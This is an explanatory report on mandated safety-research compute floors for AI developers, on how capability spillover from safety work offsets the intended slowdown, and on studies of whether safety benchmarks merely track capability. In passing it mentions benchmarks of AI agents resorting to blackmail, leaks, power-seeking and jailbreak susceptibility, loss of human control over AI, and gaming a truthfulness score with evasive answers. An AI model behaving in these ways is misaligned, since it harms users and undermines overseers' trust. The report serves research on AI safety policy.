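# Capability spillovers from mandated AI safety research

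## Safety floors and the slowdown they are expected to cause

A safety floor is a rule that requires an AI developer to devote at least a set share of its compute or research budget to safety research. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that a developer uses to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm at a given level of capability, while capability research is meant to make them able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Supporters of floors hope for more safety research, and many also hope to slow capability progress, since chips being used for safety research can't be used for capability research at the same time. The resulting delay is called the slowdown effect.

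Some safety research also makes models more capable. A training method that teaches a model to follow instructions, for example, may both reduce harmful behaviour and give customers a better product. Capability progress that results from work a firm does as safety research is a capability spillover. It cancels part of the slowdown, and the share it cancels is the offset. If a floor alone would delay a milestone by six months and spillover brings the milestone forward by two, the offset is a third and four months of slowdown remain. How much slowdown would remain in practice depends on which safety research firms do and how much capability it produces.

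Most of the evidence concerns four kinds of safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well with people or with a model of their judgements. Interpretability and evaluation research develops tools for looking inside a model and tests of its capabilities and tendencies. Work on reliability and safeguards tries to make models fail less often and to stop people from misusing them. Automated safety research uses AI agents to do the research.

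### How a developer divides its compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a frontier developer (one that builds the most capable models of its time) that divides its chips among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions or write code, and capability research means training stronger models and testing better methods. Gan's reference case gives 50% of compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

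That split is a modelling assumption, and real developers may devote a larger share of their compute to research. Gan calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which capability research takes 64% of compute, other research 4%, customers 19% and the classifiers that check for misuse 4%, with 7% idle. Outsiders mostly have to estimate these numbers, as Epoch AI does for the research and inference compute of five large developers in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

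A smaller share for capability research slows progress, though less than proportionally. In Gan's model the pace of progress follows an equation of this form:

pace = A(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the developer's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and A(F) is the research productivity of a model at capability level F, which rises as models get better at helping with research. The exponent ε lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. If ε is 0.5, halving x cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was.

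Suppose a floor raises safety research from 5% to 25% of all compute in Gan's reference case, and all 20 points come out of capability research, whose share falls from 50% to 30%. At any given date and level of capability, capability progress is then about 77% as fast as before. Gan's reference developer needs 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. With total compute doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, solving the equation for the smaller share gives about 21 months, so the fivefold increase in safety research delays the developer by roughly three months.

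The expected delay of three months is short for a cut in the research share from 50% to 30%, partly because the developer's total compute grows so quickly. After about four and a half months, 30% of its compute is as many chips as 50% was at the start. For comparison, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. A cap limits capability research directly, whereas a floor reduces it only if the safety compute is taken from capability research.

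The added safety compute may not all come from capability research. If capability research and customers each give up ten points, the same calculation gives a delay of about 1.3 months. If customers give up all twenty, capability research keeps its share, and the floor adds a good deal of safety research without delaying any milestone. A floor alone leaves this choice to the firm. The funding split, which is the fraction of added safety compute taken from capability research, is therefore best treated as unknown. It could be anywhere from none to all, and the size of the slowdown depends on it.

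Even the three-month case allows for little spillover. Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by committing to a constant safety share before knowing how safety research works, but only if safety work does not also advance capability.

### Pledges and proposals

The best-known number came from OpenAI, which pledged in July 2023 to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, meaning ensuring that AI much more capable than people acts as its developers intend. Because the pledge covered only compute secured to date, the amount stayed fixed while the company's total grew. If that total had doubled every year, the pledged compute would have been a little over 1% of it after four years. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team that was to use the compute, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote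 on leaving that the team had at times struggled for compute, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the promised share.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues went further in 2024 and called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Their target is measured in money, which pays for salaries and data as well as chips, and "ethical use" covers more than safety research as defined above. A firm could partly meet such a target by hiring people, with little effect on the compute available for capability research.

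Proposals for binding floors came in 2026 during a wider debate about slowing AI down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement did not include a minimum share for safety. A week later the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which proposed that the government require each company to devote minimum shares of its compute to outside customers (for example, 70%) and to what the paper calls transparent safety compute (for example, 25%).

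Together the two minimums leave at most 5% of compute for everything else, including capability research. This gets around the funding problem, because a firm that must use at least 70% of its chips to serve customers cannot go below that share to free up compute for safety. But it also makes spillover more important. By simple proportion, if a unit of safety compute advanced capability even a fifth as much as a unit of capability research compute, the 25% for safety would yield as much capability progress as using all of the remaining 5% for capability research.

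Lifland and colleagues recognized that safety research can advance capability, and they did not want auditors to have to separate the two. Auditors would instead check that the company publishes all code and outputs from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. A firm that made a capability advance with that compute would have to share it with competitors, which weakens the motive to pursue one, and outsiders could spot flagrant abuse. Publication does less to limit unintended spillover. If a safety method happened to make models more capable, every developer could then use it.

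Larsen and Dean, who also contributed to the August post, took a stricter position in November. Their accounting scheme counts any compute that improves capability as capability research, even when the work also improves safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

The same month, ptd (2026) made a smaller request in a post on the forum LessWrong, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The post asked companies to commit 25% of compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and to raise the share after that. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where, by ptd's reading, safety accounts for at least 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs.

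The trigger of 205 rests on a looser analogy with nuclear accidents. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 to 6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169, and ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. The two sums are roughly seven doublings apart, which takes the index from 169 to 204. ptd admits that this reasoning is heavily simplified, and that 25% is very little to ask so late, since the AI Futures Project's model places AI that outperforms top experts at about 210. ptd argues, however, that companies might accept 25%, and that a precedent would make stronger measures easier later.

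None of these four is law. OpenAI's 20% was a voluntary pledge, and the other three are proposals. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes a conditional version that would encourage companies to move resources toward customers or safety research only once automated AI research passes a risk threshold. In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined five principles for possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. They do not include a minimum safety share, although a law on pacing could take that form.

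### What developers spend now

How much a floor would constrain firms depends on what they already do. One useful public source is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying that it tracks compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Verifiability is also much of the appeal of defining a floor in terms of compute.

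In the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosure. Within the part of that research that AI carries out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. They exclude work that advances both capability and safety, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. Anthropic also says the share is a poor guide to total effort, because safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model.

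How a floor treats mixed work matters most for spillover, because much of the spillover would come from that work. The 6% figure covers research that Anthropic does not regard as advancing capability. A floor that also counted mixed work would start from a higher level, which Anthropic has not published, and the company could meet some of the requirement without reallocating any compute. A loosely worded floor might also count monitoring, which is not research but can use a lot of compute, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

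Anthropic's 6% also cannot be compared directly with the proposed 25%. Anthropic's figure is a share of research and development compute, whereas the August proposal's is a share of all compute, including compute used to serve customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, safety and capability research together use 68% of all compute. Safety research alone uses 4% of all compute, or about 6% of research compute, which happens to match Anthropic's figure.

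For a developer with that split, a floor of 25% of research compute would require moving 13 percentage points of total compute to safety research if all of it came from capability research. If it all came from serving customers, the figure would be about 17 points, because total research compute would grow too. A floor of 25% of all compute would require moving 21 points. Serving customers uses only 19 points in the example, so even a firm that stopped serving them would have to take some compute from elsewhere.

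## How to calculate the offset

The size of the offset depends on two numbers, the funding split and the spillover rate. The floor itself determines neither.

The funding split, φ, is 0.5 if safety grows by ten percentage points and capability research shrinks by five. (Gan's papers use the letter φ for research productivity, which appears above as A(F).)

The spillover rate, χ, is the capability progress from one unit of added safety compute, as a fraction of what the same unit would yield in capability research. At a χ of 0.2, a chip used for safety research advances capability a fifth as much as a chip used for capability research. The calculation is the same whether every safety project contributes a little or one project in five is capability research labeled as safety.

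### Adding spillover to the model

Gan sets ε, the exponent in the pace equation above, at 1/2. An appendix to the paper adds spillover by counting safety compute as capability compute at a discount:

pace relative to the reference case = ((x + χs) / (x₀ + χs₀))^ε

Here x and s are the shares of compute that go to capability research and safety research under the floor, and x₀ and s₀ are the reference shares of 50% and 5%. The 45% for customers does not appear because, in this model, serving customers does not advance capability. The numerator, x + χs, is the developer's effective capability compute.

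The denominator includes the old safety share because that 5% was producing spillover before the floor, and the reference case's 18-month timetable already reflects it. With χ at 0.2, effective capability compute before the floor is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.51. A simpler formula that counted spillover only from the added safety compute would change the results by about a tenth of a percentage point.

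### A worked example

Suppose a floor raises safety research from 5% to 15% of all compute, and χ is 0.2. The numbers below come from putting these shares, which are not Gan's, into Gan's formula.

If all ten points come from capability research, its share falls to 40%. Without spillover, the pace would be (0.40 / 0.50)^½, or 89.4% of the reference pace, a slowdown of 10.6%. With spillover, effective capability compute is 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.43, the pace is (0.43 / 0.51)^½, and the slowdown is 8.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other sources of the ten points. Its last column converts the change of pace into a delay in reaching AI that outperforms top experts.

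| Who gives up the ten points | Capability share | Pace without spillover | Pace with χ = 0.2 | Delay without and with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research (φ = 1) | 40% | 10.6% slower | 8.2% slower | 1.3 months; 1.0 month |
| Half each (φ = 0.5) | 45% | 5.1% slower | 3.0% slower | 0.6 months; 0.3 months |
| Customers (φ = 0) | 50% | unchanged | 1.9% faster | none; 0.2 months early |

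The same spillover cancels a larger share of the slowdown when customers pay part of the cost. The share is 23% if the whole cost comes out of capability research and 42% if customers pay half. If customers pay all of it, there is no slowdown to cancel, and the floor makes capability progress slightly faster than it would be with no rule.

A larger floor loses somewhat more. With spillover, the three-month delay calculated earlier for a rise to 25% shrinks to about 2.2 months.

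### Two rules of thumb

Write Δ for the added safety share. Capability research falls by φΔ and safety research rises by Δ, so effective capability compute becomes

x + χs = (x₀ + χs₀) − (φ − χ)Δ

Each added unit of safety compute removes φ units of capability compute and adds back χ through spillovers. If χ equals φ, a floor of any size leaves the pace of capability progress unchanged. If χ exceeds φ, the floor speeds up capability progress. With χ at 0.2, this happens whenever capability research supplies less than a fifth of the new safety compute.

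For small changes, the slowdown is close to ε(φ − χ)Δ / (x₀ + χs₀) with spillover and εφΔ / x₀ without it. The two denominators are 0.51 and 0.50, which is near enough to ignore. What remains of the slowdown is then (φ − χ) / φ, so

offset ≈ χ / φ

For the example, this formula gives 20% and 40%, slightly below the exact figures of 23% and 42%. It applies only when φ is positive, because otherwise there is no slowdown to divide by.

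The rule no longer contains the exponent ε, which is convenient because nobody knows its value well. The usual reason for setting ε below 1 is that researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper on AI-driven progress, includes a term for this duplication, so that doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

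Estimates of how much compute limits AI research differ sharply. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data on AI developers. Researchers' work can readily replace compute in the baseline model, but can hardly replace it in the model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

Uncertainty about ε greatly affects the slowdown but barely changes the offset. If all the resources for safety research come from capability research, raising ε from 0.3 to 1 increases the slowdown that would occur without spillover from 6.5% to 20%, while the offset stays at 22 or 23%.

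A floor cuts the share of compute for capability research only once. Slower growth of compute has a larger effect over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of AI time horizons (the length of the tasks that AI models can complete) by roughly 45 to 50%.

### Funding splits above one and below zero

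Under a plain floor, φ would normally lie between 0 and 1, but other rules and competition between firms can push it outside that range. Under the AI Futures Project's two minimums, for example, capability research would fall by 45 percentage points from Gan's reference share and safety research would rise by 20, so φ would be 2.25.

The rule of thumb then gives an offset of 9%, and the full formula gives about 19%. The rule fails here because it assumes small changes. Once capability research is down to 5% of compute, a little extra effective compute raises the pace a lot. Spillover from the safety share doubles effective capability compute from 5% to 10%, which shrinks the slowdown from 68% to 56%.

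Competition can make the funding split, φ, negative. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. When Gan requires each lab to put 25% of its compute into safety, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75% and leave no compute for customers. More safety research makes speed less dangerous, so each lab is willing to go faster. φ is about −1.25, and capability progress at a given date and level would be 22% faster even with no spillover.

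That result probably overstates what real firms would do. A real developer would lose revenue by taking compute from customers, but labs in this model earn nothing from serving customers along the way. Gan's models also take the growth of total compute as given, so the formula doesn't account for a developer that might respond to a floor by buying more chips to restore its old speed.

### What Gan's model shows about spillover

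Gan introduces spillover in a test of how well a regulator can do if it must fix the division of compute before anyone knows how safety research works. The test uses 13 "safety technologies", which are sets of assumptions about what safety research produces. They differ in how much protection a month of research provides, how well the knowledge carries over to stronger models, whether results grow with the absolute amount of compute, and whether danger continues after AI outperforms top experts. In three of the 13, safety compute also advances capability, with χ set to 0.2 rather than the zero used in the other ten.

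The regulator wants to minimize the probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It chooses from 11,804 fixed divisions of compute, but no capability milestone may arrive more than a year late, and customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. In Gan's main case, called full redeployment, the compute that capability research no longer needs at the end of that period goes to customers at once.

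Gan defines "regret" for each technology as the probability of catastrophe under the chosen division minus the lowest probability the regulator could have reached, within the same limits, had it known the technology in advance. The regulator picks the division whose highest regret across all 13 technologies is smallest. Under full redeployment, that division is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety research and 35.5% for customers. All the added safety research comes out of the customers' share, so φ is zero.

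In the ten technologies without spillover, this division does as well as an informed choice. Even with larger service budgets and other assumptions about redeployment, the best fixed division is always within 0.28 percentage points of the informed choice. This is partly due to the model's design. If safety work does not advance capability, a given division produces the same capability dates and the same loss to customers under every technology, so the regulator knows in advance which divisions fit its budget. It is also because, in the numerical results, the ranking of those divisions barely changes across the ten technologies.

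With spillover, the worst regret rises to 5.90 points. This occurs in a technology where safety research also grows with the absolute amount of compute, but the cause is easier to see in the technology that adds only spillover to the baseline. There, the chosen division leaves a 58.7% probability of catastrophe, compared with 58.1% in the baseline, so spillover itself does little harm. Most of the regret arises because an informed regulator could have lowered the probability to 53.2%.

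Spillover brings better models to customers sooner, which makes up for some of the compute they lose. By the formula above, a regulator who knew that χ was 0.2 could cut capability research to 47.6% and raise safety to 16.9%, and every milestone would still arrive on its original date. Without spillover, the same division would delay capability, and customers would lose more than the 11.5% limit allows. A regulator who doesn't know whether χ is 0.2 or zero therefore cannot choose this division.

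In the test, learning whether spillover exists would reduce the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would leave it at 5.90. This is because spillover changes which divisions are affordable, whereas weak research changes how much protection each affordable division provides but hardly changes which is best. Gan assumes that the regulator gets this information free and without error, so the comparison does not measure what a real study of spillover would be worth.

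The regulator in this test cares about preventing catastrophe, not about delay for its own sake. When χ is 0.2, capability progresses about 1.8% faster under the chosen division than it would with no floor, which is a bad result for someone who supports a floor because it should slow capability.

Spillover weakens some rules more than others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares several rules at χ = 0.2. With spillover, a safety floor at customers' expense lowers the probability of catastrophe by 27.7 percentage points instead of 29.1. A pause that moves all capability compute into safety research lowers it by 48.7 points instead of 54.8. Safety research has 55% of compute during such a pause, and by the formula its spillover alone keeps capability progress at 46% of the normal pace.

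A cap on monthly risk fares worst in that comparison. It lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10.5 points without spillover but raises it by 23.9 points with spillover. This is probably because a developer in the model normally meets the cap by moving compute from capability research to safety research. When safety research also advances capability, the developer may have to use some of that compute to serve customers instead, and so learn less about safety.

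All these results assume a χ of 0.2, which Gan did not derive from data and compares only with zero. If half of the resources for a floor came from capability research, the rule of thumb would give an offset of 10% at a χ of 0.05, and at a χ of 0.6 the floor would speed up capability progress.

### What a constant χ leaves out

Spillover may come mostly from a few large discoveries, but using a single number assumes that safety research produces it steadily. Suppose one safety project in a hundred advances capability as much as twenty capability projects of the same size, and the other 99 contribute nothing. The average χ is 0.2, yet a random sample of 50 projects would have about a 60% chance of showing no spillover at all. A large discovery may also have lasting effects. A better training method makes later research more productive, which in Gan's equation would mean a higher A(F), not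 just extra compute while the project runs.

The offset depends on the spillover from the research that a floor adds, which may differ from the average for the safety research that firms already do. Suppose χ is 0.5 for a developer's existing 5% and 0.1 for the next ten points, all taken from capability research. The slowdown is then 9.0%. An analyst who measured only the existing work and applied 0.5 to everything would predict 4.9%. The analyst could also overestimate the slowdown, since firms choose which projects to add and may prefer the ones that help their products.

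The formula also assumes that spillover arrives immediately. If safety ideas take longer than capability ideas to improve capabilities, the effective χ is lower, because the developer's compute keeps growing in the meantime. With compute doubling every six months, spillover that arrives six months late comes from half as much compute as the same share provides when it arrives, so a χ of 0.2 acts like 0.1. A delay of a year reduces it to 0.05. In an 18-month period, ideas that take a year to improve capabilities would matter only if they came from the first six months.

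Finally, χ as defined here covers one developer, but ideas often reach others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes AI safety research as mostly intangible, like other AI research, and discusses spillovers as one reason markets may supply too little of it. Such spillovers can also spread capability gains. If three equal labs each had a χ of 0.2, and each could use all the others' findings without overlap, every lab would benefit as if χ were 0.6. In the example where all the money comes from capability research, the slowdown would fall from 10.6% to 3.8%, rather than to the 8.2% expected with a χ of 0.2. Real findings overlap, so the effect would probably be smaller, but a developer that measured only its own gains would still underestimate the total.

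Publication would spread such gains further, but in Gan's model of competing labs it can also slow the race. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this because labs publish late and keep some research private, and because foreign rivals can read the results too. A floor that required labs to publish only their safety research would leave the rest of their capability research private, so they could share the spillover and still have a reason to race.

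## When safety research is also capability research

Replacing Gan's assumed χ of 0.2 with a measured value would require knowing how safety work makes models more capable and detecting when it does. Safety researchers have written a good deal about both, mostly to decide which projects to work on.

### Four routes from safety work to capability

Safety research is most clearly also capability research when a safety method directly improves performance. For example, a team might train a coding model to reread its instructions before acting so that it stops deleting files it wasn't asked to delete, and the model might then also pass more programming tests.

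Safety research can also produce knowledge that guides later engineering. A team investigating why its model invents sources might trace the problem to duplicated pages in the training data. Another team could later remove the duplicates and get a better model from the same compute.

Safety research can also contribute to capabilities through its tools and infrastructure, even when it produces no new discovery. For example, a safety group might build a thousand simulated offices to watch AI agents for misconduct, and a capability group at the same lab could then train its own agents in them.

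Finally, safety improvements can earn customers' trust and bring in revenue that pays for more development. For example, a bank might reject an assistant that leaks client data, then sign a contract once a new safeguard stops the leaks. The developer could then spend that money on chips.

A direct improvement can show up in the next model, while knowledge and tools may take years to improve capabilities, so their effective χ is lower. Revenue instead raises the developer's total compute, so a χ measured from research results alone would leave out its effect. In the earlier example where a floor takes ten points from capability research, enough revenue for 5% more chips would shrink the slowdown from 10.6% to 8.3%, about as much as a χ of 0.2 does.

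*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives a similar list for alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. It adds that people may deliberately divert alignment resources to capability work, and that alignment work can raise interest in building more capable AI. It also describes a "dangerous valley", where alignment work makes a system safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. A safeguard that wins a contract could have that effect.

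Some spillover would have happened anyway, because capability researchers vastly outnumber safety researchers and might soon have made the same discoveries. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Charlie Steiner doubts that this makes spillover negligible. Only about 50 papers at a large machine learning conference in 2022 dealt with robustness in deep learning, so one good paper is a noticeable part of that field. Few of those papers were written with very powerful AI in mind, and Steiner guesses that a safety researcher who does have it in mind is competing with the equivalent of about ten others. Steiner worries more about safety work that helps create an entirely new capability than about work that makes existing products 5% better.

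### The safety-capabilities balance

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a test for individual projects. In it, a researcher starts from model A and wants a better score on some safety measure. Models B and C both score better, but only C is also more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's added capability a capabilities externality. They use general capability to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems.

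They do not treat the added capability as a bonus, because they think greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety. A smarter model makes fewer mistakes, but it can do more damage if it acts destructively or someone misuses it. A better safety score therefore doesn't show that model C is safer overall than model A.

Safety and capability research can each advance the other. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, makes models more accurate and helps them cope with unusual inputs. An agent with a better internal model of the world is more capable and may cause fewer accidents. An agent that plans further ahead can complete harder tasks and may avoid irreversible actions. Conversely, training a model on users' preferences (as RLHF does) tends to make it more intelligent, since users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest teaching models about lasting human values,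 such as knowledge and friendship, instead of preferences about tasks.

Capability research alone improves some safety scores, so Hendrycks and Mazeika judge a safety project by whether it makes differential progress, meaning that it improves safety beyond what would have happened by default. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike what the model normally sees. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones are generally better at this. Improving detection only by making a classifier more accurate therefore doesn't count as differential progress, but improving it at the same accuracy does. They want researchers to test each safety method on standard capability measures as well as on its own goal, and to report both effects.

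One objection is that researchers need more capable models to study some long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems do not require such models, and that safety researchers can leave capability work to the rest of the field and use the results. The dispute now extends to AI systems that do safety research. The LessWrong post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues against speeding up the capabilities most useful for such research. Its author expects more capable models to become good at this research anyway, and thinks it will be harder to make them trustworthy enough to do it.

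Differential progress is a matter of degree. The post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that most practical alignment techniques both bring powerful AI closer and improve the chance that it turns out well, so sorting them into two categories is a mistake.

The ratio of safety to capability also differs from the spillover rate, χ. Suppose a new training method and a new filter each take one unit of safety compute to develop. The training method raises a safety score by ten points and advances capability half as much as a unit of capability research would. The filter raises the score by one point and advances capability a tenth as much. The training method has the better ratio, with 20 points of safety per unit of capability against the filter's ten, but it also has the higher spillover rate, 0.5 against 0.1. Someone who mainly wants safer models should fund the training method, while someone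 who supports a floor to cause delay might prefer the filter.

### How the safetywashing study worked

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of default progress to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable. A developer can use such a benchmark to present a capability gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

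They began with a table that had one row for each of 26 chat models and one column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. After rescaling every column to the same average and spread, they found the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component. If B is the rescaled table and w is the list of weights (scaled to length one), then

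capability score of model i = (B × w)ᵢ

This number captured about 71% of the variation in the table, so Ren and colleagues treated it as general capability. They then ran the models on each safety benchmark, arranged the results so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between the safety and capability scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 0.40 as low.

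| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike across age, gender and race | 0.33 |
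| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Results were similar for training compute, with correlations of 0.82 for ETHICS and −0.67 for sycophancy. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the results, argues that developers may have only a small compute budget for safety during an intelligence explosion and should not spend it on goals that amount to making models smarter. This conclusion is also relevant to mandated floors on safety research.

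The correlations describe open models current in early 2024, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. The paper does not claim that the same values would hold for more capable models, and it notes that TruthfulQA scores were less closely correlated with scale when models were weaker.

### Results since 2024

Newer studies, mostly of AI agents, find that the link between capability and safety depends heavily on the safety measure. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success on retail tasks, at 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they enlarged the sample to about 40 models, the correlation rose to 0.34 for jailbreaks and weakened to −0.16 for blackmail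 and leaks, though chance could explain both changes. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between its overall safety score and capability.

Even within a single benchmark, safety measures can differ widely in how strongly they correlate with general capability. R-Judge has models label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe, and its headline score correlates at 0.76 with MMLU. Wang and colleagues found that, across 20 models, the share of harmless records a model correctly labels safe correlates at only 0.16 with MMLU. Across their first nine models, the correlation was 0.85. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for eight phone-using agents, whose general capability correlates at 0.91 with one safety measure and at 0.24 with another.

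The finding that half of the benchmarks track capability also depends on which tests people call safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a test of very hard science questions, because its creators proposed it for research on supervising AI. They also included Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, as a measure of alignment with human preferences. Wang and colleagues use GPQA to measure capability, and *PropensityBench* uses the Arena ranking the same way. This supports Ren and colleagues' view that these tests mostly measure capability, but it also means that the fraction might be different for a list of safety benchmarks drawn up today.

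The benchmarks that correlate weakly with capabilities also don't measure a single underlying quantity called safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 study's code and data to compare nine of these benchmarks with one another. Many were barely correlated, though the three jailbreak tests were a clear exception.

### What the correlations leave open

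A high correlation does not imply a high spillover rate, χ. The correlations are calculated across finished models that differ in size, training data and developer. They show that more capable models tend to score better on a benchmark, whereas χ depends on whether research aimed at the benchmark makes models more capable.

A high correlation could also arise because newer models are more capable and have had more safety work, as shash42, a reader of the 2024 post, suggested. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal link and depend on the choice of models. Wang and colleagues make the same caveat about their results. When they compared only models from the same developer, the correlations varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for jailbreaks, although each developer contributed few models.

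Successful safety research can even produce a high correlation between safety and capability. adamk and colleagues hope for training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. If every developer adopted a refusal training method that worked better in smarter models, refusals of harmful requests would correlate more closely with capability, even if the method added no capability.

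A low correlation between safety and capability scores is equally weak evidence that spillover is absent. The simulated offices in the example above, or revenue from a safeguard, could greatly speed up capability research without changing that correlation. Knowledge is also hard to trace because, as Richard Ngo argues in *Defining alignment research*, great research often connects fields in ways that become clear only later, as when physicists studying the motions of the stars arrived at laws for objects on Earth. Ngo also gives the example of research on overseeing AI whose work people cannot easily check. Its techniques can catch misbehavior, but Ngo expects them to become important for producing high-quality training data too. Ngo would therefore sort research by its approach, and favors work on rare, worst-case failures and on how models think rather than work that raises average performance.

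A more direct measurement would compare the capabilities of two copies of a model at equal training compute, only one of them trained with the new safety method. The developer would then estimate how much capability research would have produced the same gain. If the safety project used 100 units of compute and capability teams typically need 20 for a gain of that size, χ is 0.2. This would measure direct improvements in performance but not later uses of the knowledge or tools.

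Calibration shows how much depends on the exact measure. A well-calibrated model that is 70% confident in its answers is right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of the gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy in the tests by Ren and colleagues, while a measure called RMS calibration error correlated at only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score combines two things:

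Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

A model is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. This is true of a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and of one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better), and the difference comes entirely from accuracy. A team can therefore lower the Brier score through capability research alone. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error leaves accuracy out, since it is the square root of the average squared gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. Work on reducing it could still have capability spillovers, because an agent with better confidence estimates can recheck only its doubtful steps and may finish more tasks with the same compute.

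Truthfulness combines even more properties. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and work on accuracy is plainly capability research. Scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version have a 0.81 correlation with capability. When chat models write their own answers, the correlation is 0.33 if an evasive reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and 0.73 if uninformative replies lower the score. For base models, which have had no chat training, the correlations are 0.75 and 0.50 respectively. A developer could raise the more lenient score by teaching a model to evade more questions, which would make it less useful and no more capable. Another developer might get the same improvement by teaching the model more facts, which would also make it more capable.

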